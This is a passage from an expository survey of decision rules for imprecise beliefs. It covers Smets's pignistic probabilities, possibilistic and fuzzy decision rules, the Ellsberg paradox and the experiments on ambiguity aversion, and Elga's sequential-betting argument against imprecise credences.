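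That is a convincing objection to treating maximality as the only test of a choice, at least when nearly all of the set favours one option. With Hill's nested sets, the agent could say she is confident, though not maximally confident, that the gamble is better. The objection is less helpful with the charities, where the range extends well to either side of zero. Halving the donation's largest possible effect on extinction would still leave its expected value ranging from −4 to 6 lives.

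## Choosing an action with belief functions, possibility measures and fuzzy goals

Every belief function determines a credal set, so an agent with a belief function could use maximality, maximin or any other rule for credal sets. Smets thought she should maximise expected utility instead. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* separates two levels of belief. At the credal level, the agent holds a belief function and combines evidence. When she has to act, she moves to the "pignistic" level (from *pignus*, Latin for a bet), where she converts the belief function into a probability function.

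### Splitting the uncommitted mass

The conversion divides the mass of each set equally among the states in it. If |A| is the number of states in A, the pignistic probability of a state x is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, summed over every set A that contains x.

When the two witnesses disagreed about snow, Dempster's rule left a mass of 0.31 on snow, 0.48 on no snow and 0.21 uncommitted. Splitting the uncommitted mass equally between snow and no snow gives snow a probability of about 0.41, so a ticket that pays $100 if it snows is worth about $41.

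The main alternative uses lower and upper expectations. To find the lower expectation, the agent multiplies each set's mass by the worst payoff among its states and adds up the results. The upper expectation uses the best payoff instead. Here, the ticket has a lower expectation of $31 and an upper expectation of $52. A cautious agent who goes by the lower expectation would not pay $35 for the ticket, but Smets's agent would.

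Smets wanted a probability function at the pignistic level because it protects the agent from Dutch books. He argued for equal division on the grounds that the conversion should be linear. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two situations the agent will be in. In one she has no evidence about snow, and in the other she is certain that it won't snow. She could convert each belief function separately, getting probabilities of 0.5 and 0 for snow, and average them to get 0.25. Or she could first average the belief functions, which puts 0.5 on "no snow" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted, and then convert the result. Smets requires both methods to give the same answer. Given some less controversial conditions, such as that the names of the states don't matter, equal division is the only conversion that meets this requirement.

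A rival conversion makes each state's probability proportional to its plausibility. It isn't linear, since averaging before converting would give snow 1/3 in this example. But it fits Dempster's rule better, because the agent gets the same answer whether she converts before or after combining evidence. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2018) knows of no argument for using it to make decisions.

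With Smets's conversion, it matters whether the agent combines the evidence before or after converting it to probabilities. If both witnesses predict snow, combining their reports and then converting gives snow a probability of 0.94. Converting each report first gives 0.80 and 0.85, and a Bayesian who started from even odds and combined these as independent evidence would reach 0.96. The belief function therefore affects what the agent does, even though she always bets like a precise Bayesian.

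### The return of the indifference principle

Dividing mass equally is much like the principle of indifference, which tells an agent to give possibilities equal probabilities when she has no reason to favour any of them. Smets elsewhere called that principle "a very dangerous tool", but described his own conversion as a generalised version of it. Giang and Shenoy find this ironic in *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions*, because avoiding the principle was the main motivation for using belief functions.

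An example from Denœux shows the danger. An investor knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur, and two of the stocks she is considering have these payoffs:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock A | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 |
| Stock B | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41 |

She prefers B. Now suppose she splits scenario 1 in two, according to whether there is life on Mars. The average over the four states is 42.5 for A and 36.25 for B, so she prefers A. If she then learned that there was no life on Mars, she would have three states again and switch back to B. The conversion causes this problem, not her belief function, which is vacuous both before and after the split.

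Likewise, if the agent distinguishes morning, afternoon and evening snow, three quarters of the uncommitted mass goes to snow, and its probability rises from 0.41 to 0.47. Denœux reports a theorem by Wilson that, across all ways of subdividing the states, the pignistic expectation ranges from the lower expectation to the upper one. An agent with no reason to prefer one subdivision to another is therefore left with the interval she started with.

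Smets answered that she must choose a "betting frame", a list of the states that matter for the bet, before converting. This is easy for a horse race but harder for economic scenarios. If she knows only a range of possible chances, Smets's *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* includes those chances in the frame. The result is the same as starting with a uniform distribution over all probability functions and conditioning on the range. For example, if she knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 1, she bets as if it were 0.6. A precise Bayesian with a uniform prior would do the same, and would face the same question about why the prior should be uniform.

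Smets (2005) also argued that linearity is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts expected utility. Denœux and Shenoy (2019), in *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions*, call the argument technical and not very compelling. Even if it succeeds, it establishes only how the agent should divide the mass once she has a frame, not which frame to use. So she does rely on the indifference principle when she acts, but only to divide the uncommitted mass, which is 0.21 with the two witnesses and 1 with no evidence.

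Denœux and Shenoy raise another objection. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of four states is actual. One act pays $0, $1, $1,000 and $1,000 in those states, and another pays $0, $0, $999 and $1,000. The first act is never worse and sometimes better. But its possible payoffs, $0, $1 and $1,000, average $334, while the other act's, $0, $999 and $1,000, average $666. If the agent divides the mass equally among the possible payoffs, she will choose the worse act. If she divides it equally among the states, the averages are $500.25 and $499.75, and she will choose the better one. The example is a good reason to convert beliefs about states rather than payoffs, but it doesn't refute the conversion itself.

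A rule that doesn't depend on the frame has a different drawback. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on each act's best and worst payoffs if splitting a state never matters, better payoffs never count against an act, and some further conditions hold. An act that pays $1,000 in 99 states and nothing in one is then no better than an act that pays $1,000 in one state and nothing in 99. This sounds absurd, perhaps only because we can't help thinking of the hundred states as about equally likely.

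To extend Hurwicz's criterion to belief functions, the agent applies it within each set, with a weight of α on the worst payoff, and then averages the results using the masses. The snow ticket is again worth $41 with α = 1/2, but only about $35 with α = 0.8. Smets's conversion has no setting for caution, but it requires the agent to choose a frame, and the evidence doesn't determine the frame any more than it determines α.

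### Pessimistic and optimistic utilities

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed rules for agents who can rank states by possibility and outcomes by desirability but can't say how large the differences are. If π(s) is the possibility of state s and u(s) is the utility of an act's outcome in s, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the act has two qualitative utilities:

- Its pessimistic utility is the minimum, over all states, of max(1 − π(s), u(s)).
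- Its optimistic utility is the maximum, over all states, of min(π(s), u(s)).

An act has a high pessimistic utility if every state in which it turns out badly is nearly impossible. It has a high optimistic utility if it turns out well in at least one quite possible state.

Suppose the walker who lost her umbrella can go straight to the office or phone around first:

| Where the umbrella is | Possibility | Utility of going to the office | Utility of phoning |
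|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bus | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Café | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Pessimistic utility** | | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Optimistic utility** | | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A pessimist phones and an optimist goes to the office. The café has the worst outcomes, but its possibility is too low to affect the pessimistic utilities. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* therefore describes the pessimistic rule as a weighted version of choosing the act with the best worst case. *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* asks how a decision maker is supposed to know whether she is a pessimist or an optimist, and what she should do if she isn't sure.

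Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, derive both rules from preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. They keep his requirement of a complete and transitive ranking, and his assumption that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but drop the sure-thing principle. For the pessimistic rule, they add three conditions:

- Replacing an act's outcomes on some event with a constant outcome y never gives a worse act than replacing them with a constant outcome that is worse than y.
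- If the agent prefers f to g and also to a sure outcome y, she still prefers f after every outcome of g worse than y has been raised to y.
- If she prefers both g and h to f, she also prefers to f an act that always gives the worse of g's and h's outcomes.

The last condition is what makes her a pessimist, and it is very strong. Most people would prefer either a $100 bet on heads or a $100 bet on tails to a sure $1. But an act that always gives the worse outcome of the two bets pays nothing, so these preferences violate the condition. A pessimist satisfies it because, if she considers both sides of the coin fully possible, she values each bet at 0 and takes the dollar.

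The rules also assume that possibility and utility share a scale, since each formula compares one with the other. The agent can connect the two by asking which sure outcome is as good as a bet on a given event, but this takes more than separate rankings of states and outcomes. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a shared scale is a strong assumption, and report that methods without it are either indecisive or very risky.

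### The drowning effect

Suppose there are two states, with possibilities of 1 and 0.3, and two acts:

| | State with possibility 1 | State with possibility 0.3 | Pessimistic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.7 | 0.7 | min(0.7, 0.7) = 0.7 |
| g | 0.7 | 0.9 | min(0.7, 0.9) = 0.7 |

The acts tie, although g is never worse than f and is better in a state that might well be actual. This is the drowning effect, in which one state determines an act's value and differences in the other states have no effect. The rule also violates the sure-thing principle, because the agent's preference between the acts depends on an outcome they share. If both acts paid 1 in the fully possible state, their pessimistic utilities would be 0.7 for f and 0.9 for g, and she would prefer g.

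The effect can be large. Dubois and colleagues imagine a lottery whose prize changes from a seaside trip to a less attractive mountain trip. Suppose the trips have utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and losing has a utility of 0. If winning has a necessity of 0.5, the lottery has a pessimistic utility of 0.5 with either prize. If winning has a necessity of 0.8, a ticket for the mountain trip has a pessimistic utility of 0.7, the same as the trip itself. An expected utility maximiser would value the ticket less after the change in both cases, and would always prefer the trip to a ticket that might lose. Dubois and colleagues reply that averaging treats a decision as if the agent faced it repeatedly, whereas their rules are for single decisions. Even if this is a reason not to average, it doesn't explain why the agent should be indifferent between f and g.

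*Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* discusses two lexicographic repairs, which break ties with further comparisons. One compares acts by pessimistic utility and then, if they tie, by optimistic utility. This doesn't help here, since the optimistic utilities of f and g are also both 0.7.

Hélène Fargier and Régis Sabbadin's repair works better. It replaces the minimum with "leximin", which compares the lowest values of the two acts, then the next lowest, and so on. Both acts have a lowest value of 0.7, but the next value is 0.7 for f and 0.9 for g, so leximin ranks g higher. Leximin alone isn't quite enough, because the inner maximum can also hide differences. If the acts gave 0.5 and 0.6 in the less possible state, the formula would turn both into 0.7. Fargier and Sabbadin refine the maximum in the same way, by comparing the larger numbers first and then the smaller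 ones.

They also related the refined rules to expected utility. When all values are in tenths and there are fewer than ten states, leximin amounts to adding up penalties: 10 for each value of 0.9, 100 for each 0.8, 1,000 for each 0.7, and so on. Leximin always prefers the act with the smaller total. Here f has a total of 2,000 and g has 1,010, so it prefers g. An agent who stops ignoring improvements by using leximin therefore chooses much like an extremely cautious expected utility maximiser.

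### Fuzzy goals

In 1970 Richard Bellman and Zadeh applied fuzzy sets to decisions in which the goals themselves are vague. Someone might want a hotel that is cheap and near the station. Bellman and Zadeh treated each goal or constraint as a fuzzy set of options, took the intersection of these sets, and recommended the option with the highest membership in it. They mainly used the minimum for the intersection, but also considered the product. For three hotels, the two operators disagree:

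| | Cheap | Near | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Hotel B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Hotel C | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

Hotel B ranks highest under the minimum and hotel C under the product. Zadeh argues that the minimum gives the largest set contained in both "cheap" and "near", but this doesn't show how much extra a traveller should pay to be closer to the station. Under the minimum, extra nearness can never make up for a high price, so a fourth hotel as cheap as B and right next to the station would only tie with B. This makes sense if cheapness and nearness are requirements and a hotel is only as good as its worst feature, but less sense if the traveller would trade one for the other.

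If she is willing to trade one rating for the other at a constant rate, she should use a weighted average of the two. B is then never the best hotel, because A scores highest when cheapness gets more than about 57% of the weight and C scores highest when it gets less. B is like the safe gamble h on the bent coin, which was the maximin choice although it was not best under any probability in the credal set.

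Assumptions about what the agent values can also justify an operator. Pownuk, Kosheleva and Kreinovich do this in *Towards Decision Making under General Uncertainty* for the related problem of valuing an investment whose possible payoffs have degrees of possibility. They assume that an investment paid in two instalments is worth the sum of what the instalments are worth separately. With a few further conditions, its value must be a weighted average of the payoffs, which rules out the minimum and maximum. Under one common fuzzy rule for "or", payoffs of $100 with degree 0.5 and $40 with degree 0.75 get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, so the investment is worth $60. But a cautious agent can reject the assumption about instalments, because one instalment may hedge the other, as a bet on tails hedges a bet on heads.

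The decision analyst Simon French made more general criticisms in the 1980s. He objected that nobody had explained what a membership of 0.6 meant in a way that would let an analyst measure it, or why a rational person should combine memberships by one operator rather than another. Expected utility theory answers both questions with axioms about preferences, though the axioms are open to dispute. Smets, who was much more sympathetic to fuzzy sets, also thought they lacked a widely accepted operational meaning like the one that betting gives to probability. French also argued that because people often start with vague preferences, an analyst should help them work out what they want instead of building the vagueness into the model. The traveller, for example, could ask herself whether price deserves more than 57% of the weight.

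The usual defence of the minimum is that people often can't supply anything better than words. If the traveller can say only that a hotel is "fairly cheap" and "very near", multiplying or averaging numbers for these phrases would give a false impression of precision, whereas the minimum needs only their order. This is a good argument against the product, but it doesn't fully justify the minimum, which needs a single order covering both goals. Squaring the ratings for nearness leaves the hotels in the same order of nearness, but B's rating falls to 0.36 and C's to 0.90, so the minimum picks C instead of B. The traveller must therefore be able to say whether B does better on nearness than on price. If she can make comparisons like that, she can probably say which of the three hotels she prefers.

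## Whether it is rational to prefer known odds

Economists developed maximin expected utility and similar rules largely in response to a problem that Daniel Ellsberg posed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble at random. You choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV:

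| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II: blue | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| III: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV: blue or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg found that people often prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the known odds both times. No single probability function fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours, and let winning have a utility of 1 and losing 0, so that a bet's expected utility is the probability of winning it. If I is better than II, then r > b. If IV is better than III, then b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts r > b. Risk aversion can't explain the choices, because all four bets have the same two payoffs and the proof works for any utilities as long as winning is better than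 losing.

The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because bets III and IV are the same as I and II except that both pay $100 on yellow instead of nothing.

Maximin expected utility allows both preferences. If the agent's credal set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, the lowest expected utilities are the lowest chances in the table. The agent therefore prefers bet I (1/3) to II (0), and IV (2/3) to III (1/3). A narrower set can give the same preferences. If blue ranges only from 0.3 to 0.4, the lowest values of II and III are 0.3 and 0.6, still below the 1/3 for I and 2/3 for IV.

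Maximality is less decisive because it ranks one bet above another only if every probability function agrees. Hill points out that this leaves both pairs of bets unranked, so an agent who follows maximality may choose the known odds but doesn't have to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katie Steele argues that credal sets can justify Ellsberg's pattern only if the agent's beliefs really are indeterminate. If an agent has an exact credence in blue but can't tell what it is, at least one of her two preferences is a mistake.

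### How people choose

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put such questions to people, many of them experts, and let them reconsider after pointing out any conflict with Savage's axioms. The economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to violate them but felt guilty about it. When Ellsberg last tested him, Savage wanted to stand by choices that violated his own principle.

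Later experiments have usually found that most people avoid ambiguity in the standard problem. *How much ambiguity aversion?* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, 2012) surveys earlier work and reports that the figure is commonly 60–70%, but that it depends on the conditions. People avoid ambiguity most when they stand to gain something and the known probability of winning is moderate or high. Some studies find that most people seek ambiguity when they stand to lose something. Other work suggests that people don't mind ambiguity when they feel knowledgeable about the subject of the bet.

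Hill gives a case in which people tend to seek ambiguity even for gains. One urn contains balls of ten colours in equal numbers, and another contains the same ten colours in unknown proportions. People asked to bet on a colour tend to choose the unknown urn. Maximin can't explain this, since the lowest chance of winning is 0.1 for the known urn and 0 for the unknown one. Hurwicz's rule can explain it if the agent puts a weight of 0.8 on the worst case and the remaining 0.2 on the best, because the unknown urn is then worth 0.2 and the known urn 0.1. With only two colours, the unknown urn would still be worth 0.2, but the known urn would be worth 0.5, so the same agent would choose the known urn.

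It may also matter whether people see the two kinds of bet side by side. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argued that people dislike ambiguity only when they compare it with something clearer. In one study, 141 Stanford undergraduates said how much they would pay for a ticket that paid $100 if a chip of a given colour came out of a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 in an unknown proportion. The average prices were:

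| | 50–50 bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Students who priced only one bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Students who priced both | $24.34 | $14.85 |

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the top row. In *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) gave questionnaires to 97 students at Carnegie Mellon. The first question asked each student about only one bag, with a prize of $55. In one pair of groups the average price was $15.33 for the 50–50 bag and $5.42 for the unknown one, and in another it was $13.65 and $6.40. They assigned whole classes to groups, so differences between classes may explain some of the gap. But Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, also found that people who saw only one kind of bet paid less for unknown odds, though the gap was smaller than when they saw both. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining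 attitudes towards ambiguity*, tested 93 people and found no support for Fox and Tversky's hypothesis. Comparing the two kinds of bet probably strengthens the aversion to unknown odds but isn't necessary for it.

Binmore and colleagues used a stricter test than most. They varied the share of red cards in a deck to find the probability of red at which each subject was indifferent between bets like I and II, and the probability at which she was indifferent between bets like III and IV. For a precise Bayesian the two probabilities are equal, and both are 1/3 if she thinks the other colours equally likely. Someone who dislikes ambiguity will accept worse odds to bet on red, so her first probability is below 1/3. She will also stay with IV when red cards are somewhat more common, so her second is above 1/3.

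In about a third of the results, both tipping points were right next to 1/3, compared with about 6% if subjects had answered at random. In the best-fitting statistical model, subjects treated the unknown colours as equally likely but sometimes strayed from this. They followed their basic preference 90% of the time when it favoured the known odds and 80% when it favoured the unknown ones. This is a real but modest aversion to ambiguity. Hurwicz's rule with much weight on the worst case fitted badly.

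A looser test would have made the aversion look stronger. Taken alone, the bets on one colour showed aversion to ambiguity in 53%, 68% and 73% of the results in the three versions of the experiment. The bets on two colours, taken alone, showed it in 65%, 46% and 48%, and random answers would have given 50%. So a study that asks each person to make a single choice can easily overstate how many people consistently prefer known odds.

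### Known odds in two stages

In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) tested whether people who dislike ambiguity also treat known odds differently when they come in two stages. He offered 142 students at the University of British Columbia bets on four urns, each holding ten balls. They chose a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The prize was $2 per urn for 104 of the students and $20 for the other 38.

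| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1: five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2: unknown proportion | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3: number of red balls drawn by lot from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4: all red or all black, with equal probability | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The chance of winning is exactly 1/2 with urns 1, 3 and 4, so anyone who multiplies out the probabilities, which economists call reducing compound lotteries, should give them the same price. Of the 23 students who priced these three urns equally, 22 also gave that price to urn 2, the unknown urn. Of the other 119, only 6 priced urns 1 and 2 equally. Halevy concluded that a theory of ambiguity aversion must also explain why people fail to reduce compound lotteries.

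The link may be weaker than it appears from these numbers. Halevy counted prices as equal only if they matched exactly, so a student who set prices carelessly would probably fail both tests. Seventeen of the 22 students who passed both had simply priced every urn at half the prize, though the association remained when Halevy left them out.

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Most of their subjects who were neutral towards ambiguity did not reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of the subjects who did were not neutral. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* describes an experiment with students and policy makers. According to its 2016 abstract, most subjects reduced compound lotteries when the probabilities were known and simple enough, and attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related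 to how people handled two-stage uncertainty when the second layer was subjective.

### Whether the preference responds to evidence

A common defence of preferring known odds is that people who do so are responding to how much evidence they have. Ellsberg thought that after judging which event is more likely, a person can still ask, "How much do I really know about the problem?" Her answer depends on how much information she has, how reliable it is and whether it conflicts, and he believed it could reasonably affect her choice. Experiments can test whether people who prefer known odds are responding to evidence in this way, but they can't establish that the preference is rational by counting the people who have it.

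Some of the results don't fit this defence. If Fox and Tversky are right, people value the unknown bag less when they also see the 50–50 bag, although they learn nothing new about the unknown one. Halevy's students knew the odds of urn 3 completely, yet on average they priced it closer to the unknown urn than to urn 1. So at least some of what looks like respect for evidence must have another cause, such as confusion or a dislike of complicated bets.

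The defence has better support from people who stood by their choices after seeing the conflict with Savage's axioms. It also has some support from the subjects of Abdellaoui and colleagues who reduced compound lotteries but weren't neutral towards ambiguity. They all came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the sample, so it is hard to attribute their attitudes to an inability to multiply probabilities. Ellsberg reports that Raiffa drew a different lesson from such cases, that people needed more drill in following the axioms. Persistence on reflection is a reason to doubt that the sure-thing principle is obvious, but it doesn't prove the principle false.

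Defenders also need to explain why having less evidence should count against a bet. The proportion of blue marbles may be lower than 1/3, but it may equally well be higher. Maximin gives all the weight to the bad possibilities, which makes an agent with vacuous beliefs extremely cautious. She can avoid this with a narrower credal set, but nothing she knows about the urn supports any particular limits, so her evidence alone doesn't explain her caution.

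### Suspicion of rigged odds

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that the preference for known odds is a habit carried over from ordinary life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains their view, people who offer us bets often know something we don't, or can influence the outcome, so we learn to be wary. Someone who applies this rule of thumb to a bet on an urn will behave as Ellsberg described, and a model with precise probabilities can reproduce her choices.

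Suppose she suspects that whoever offers a bet can fill the urn to make her lose. When the choice is between red and blue, she expects few blue marbles, so she bets on red. When it is between III and IV, she expects many blue marbles and few yellow ones, because that would make III more likely to lose, so she chooses IV. Her credence in blue differs between the two cases because she believes she is facing different urns. If she knew that someone had filled a single urn before offering any bets, she could not reasonably hold both credences.

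There is some evidence for this explanation. Binmore and colleagues let subjects watch someone count out and shuffle the cards in a practice round, and suggest this may be why they found so little aversion. They also cite an experiment in which Briony Pulford found significantly more aversion after drawing attention to the possibility of deceit.

But suspicion can't easily explain some of Halevy's results. His students chose which colour to bet on, so nobody could have known in advance how to rig the unknown urn against them, yet they valued it about a fifth less than the 50–50 urn. They also put a lower value on urns 3 and 4, whose contents depended on a draw. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can reply that a habit may persist where it serves no purpose. That is plausible, but it makes their explanation harder to test.

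If people prefer known odds because the other party to a bet may be better informed, the preference is sensible in a market or a casino but a mistake with an urn that no one has rigged. Bayesians who use precise probabilities can accept this, since they also have reason to avoid unknown odds when the other party may know more. Someone who thinks the preference is reasonable even with an honest urn needs a different justification.

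Al-Najjar and Weinstein also criticised ambiguity aversion for its consequences in sequences of choices. Hill reports that Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler replied that the non-Bayesian theories' better handling of evidence outweighs such faults. Their reply depends on the claim that poor evidence should make a bet less attractive.

### What the preference can cost

Binmore and colleagues credit Raiffa with another objection. Suppose you make both of Ellsberg's choices in advance, and a fair coin then decides which one counts. If you picked I and IV, a red marble wins only under I, and a blue or yellow one only under IV, so your chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the colour. If you picked II and III, blue wins only under II, and red or yellow only under III, so your chance is again 1/2. The two plans have the same known odds, so they are equally good.

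Suppose you dislike ambiguity enough to choose I and IV even when they pay only $95. This gives you an even chance of $95, when choosing II and III would have given you an even chance of $100. You have given up $5 of the prize to avoid an ambiguity that the coin removes anyway.

An agent who uses maximin can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans, since II and III together have a higher lowest expected utility than the lower-paying I and IV. But if the coin lands before she chooses, she faces only one pair of bets and will take the $95 bet. That choice conflicts with her best plan, and critics of imprecise credences exploit this kind of inconsistency over time. Raiffa's argument is therefore convincing against someone who pays for known odds in every choice separately, but less so against someone who makes only one choice and has no coin to hedge with.

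In *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?*, Miriam Schoenfield says the main practical argument for using imprecise probabilities in decisions is that ambiguity aversion is sometimes desirable, and she challenges that premise. If she is right, people who mainly want to make good decisions need another reason to use imprecise probabilities.

An example supports her. Imagine many urns like Ellsberg's, filled by a process that favours neither blue nor yellow. Over the whole series, blue will win about as often as red, so anyone who accepts a smaller prize for betting on red will lose money on average. A defender can answer that the example assumes the process is fair to both colours, which an agent facing a single urn of unknown origin doesn't know. If she did, she would know that her chance with blue was 1/3, and there would be no ambiguity to avoid. That is a fair answer, but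 it shows only that the average loss isn't guaranteed, and doesn't give the agent a positive reason to accept a smaller prize for betting on red.

Even if Schoenfield succeeds, Kaplan and Joyce can still defend credal sets as a way of matching belief to evidence, because neither of their arguments requires anyone to prefer red. Someone could therefore hold that her credence in blue is indeterminate and still be willing to take bet II for the same prize as bet I. Aversion to ambiguity doesn't require a credal set either, as the smooth model shows.

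## Whether imprecise beliefs lead to bad sequences of choices

Levi's agent could refuse a gamble on heads one day and a gamble on tails the next, although taking both would have earned her a certain 10. Levi accepted this as a consequence of indeterminate credences. Elga treats it as a reason to reject them. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | If H | If not H | Expected value if p(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if p(H) = 0.8 |
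|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

A bookmaker offers the agent bet A and, as soon as she has decided whether to take it, offers her bet B. She knows in advance that she will be offered both bets and that her opinion about H won't change in between. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

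A precise Bayesian never refuses both bets, because she refuses A only if her credence in H is at least 0.6 and B only if it is at most 0.4. But suppose the agent's credal set gives H every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet is then worth taking under some of her probabilities and not under others, so E-admissibility and maximality let her refuse A and then refuse B. If she does, she gets nothing, when taking both bets would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks that no rational agent would refuse both, and that no plausible rule for imprecise credences forbids it. He concludes that rational agents always have exact credences.

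### Whether she may refuse both

Elga admits that he has no further argument that refusing both bets is irrational, and instead asks readers to imagine someone doing it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains that on their view a theory is at fault only if it requires an agent to make choices that are certain to leave her worse off. Permissive rules pass this test because they also allow her to accept both bets.

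Teddy Seidenfeld takes a similar view. He had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld couldn't say whether refusing both sides was cowardice, but he was sure that "cowards may be rational".

This reply isn't convincing, because Elga's agent knows that B is coming and can see that accepting both bets pays more than refusing both, whether or not it rains. If she didn't know about B, she couldn't see that A was half of a safe pair, and the reply would work. Saying that she may accept both doesn't explain why she may also refuse both, which is certain to be worse. Most of the other replies therefore look for a rule that forbids refusing both.

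### Elga's case against stricter rules

An agent could evaluate every bet using the midpoint of her probability range, which here is 0.45. She would then accept both bets, but she would also have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that if her evidence is too poor to determine an exact credence, it would be strange for it to determine an exact price.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Sarah Moss with the point that someone who follows the midpoint rule may not bet like a precise Bayesian. In Walley's second football match, for example, the midpoints of the ranges for a win, a draw and a loss are 5/12, 3/8 and 1/6, which add up to only 23/24. If the agent sold a ticket paying 1 on each result at its midpoint price, a bookmaker could buy all three for 23/24 and collect 1 whatever the result.

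Elga also considers three rules that link the agent's choices together. Under the narrowing rule, refusing A removes from her credal set every function that favoured accepting it. Her credence in H then runs from 0.6 to 0.8, so she accepts B. But she has learned nothing about the weather. Under this rule, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

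On the planning proposal, an agent who refuses A also forms a plan to accept B, and then sticks to it. On the sequence proposal, each refusal is permissible by itself but the pair is not. Elga answers both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused A and is now offered B. In another, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Accepting B has the same possible payoffs in both situations, and so does refusing it, so Elga thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one and not in the other. Breaking a plan would matter if it bothered her, but by assumption it doesn't, and Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

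Sally's case is the most persuasive part of Elga's argument, because the money she could have made on A is no longer available. A defender of the planning proposal has to say that a past decision can give her a reason to act even when that decision changes nothing she cares about.

### Working backwards from the later bet

Elga originally assumed that maximin expected utility would often let the agent refuse both bets, because it rejects each bet when she considers it alone. Seidenfeld, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that an agent who knows she follows maximin can predict what she will do about B. The lowest expected values of her four possible combinations are:

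| | Then accept B | Then refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refuse A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will accept B if she accepts A, and refuse it otherwise. In deciding about A, she is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets. Elga concedes in his errata that his argument does not work against maximin.

Chandler proves that this works for any range of probabilities. If the lowest probability of H is above 0.4, B has a positive expected value under every probability in the range, so an agent who refused A would accept B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most $0, while that of accepting A is at least $5. The proof assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs and is certain that she will remember her first choice and make the second rationally.

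Chandler left open whether maximax also passes, but a similar argument shows that it does. If the highest probability of H is above 0.4, an agent who refused A would accept B. If it is 0.4 or lower, accepting A is worth at least $5 to her and refusing it is worth nothing, so she accepts A.

Working backwards doesn't help an agent who follows a permissive rule, because the rule doesn't settle what she will do about B. Chandler shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow her to refuse both bets even with his extra assumptions. The dispute came up again in July 2026, when Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some commenters thought that working backwards was enough to defeat the argument. Others thought that a permissive rule wouldn't require the agent to accept B once A was no longer available.

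Maximin can also require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as Elga notes. Bradley's deeper objection is that it ranks every pair of options, although one reason for having imprecise credences was to leave some options unranked.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to any reply that relies on the agent predicting her own choices. Suppose someone shows you a jar of sweets and offers it to you if you can say correctly whether it holds at least 150. You might answer on a whim, and could easily have given the other answer. Mahtani thinks that people with imprecise credences treat many bets this way. The agent can't predict her decision about bet B if it will depend on her mood or the toss of a coin.

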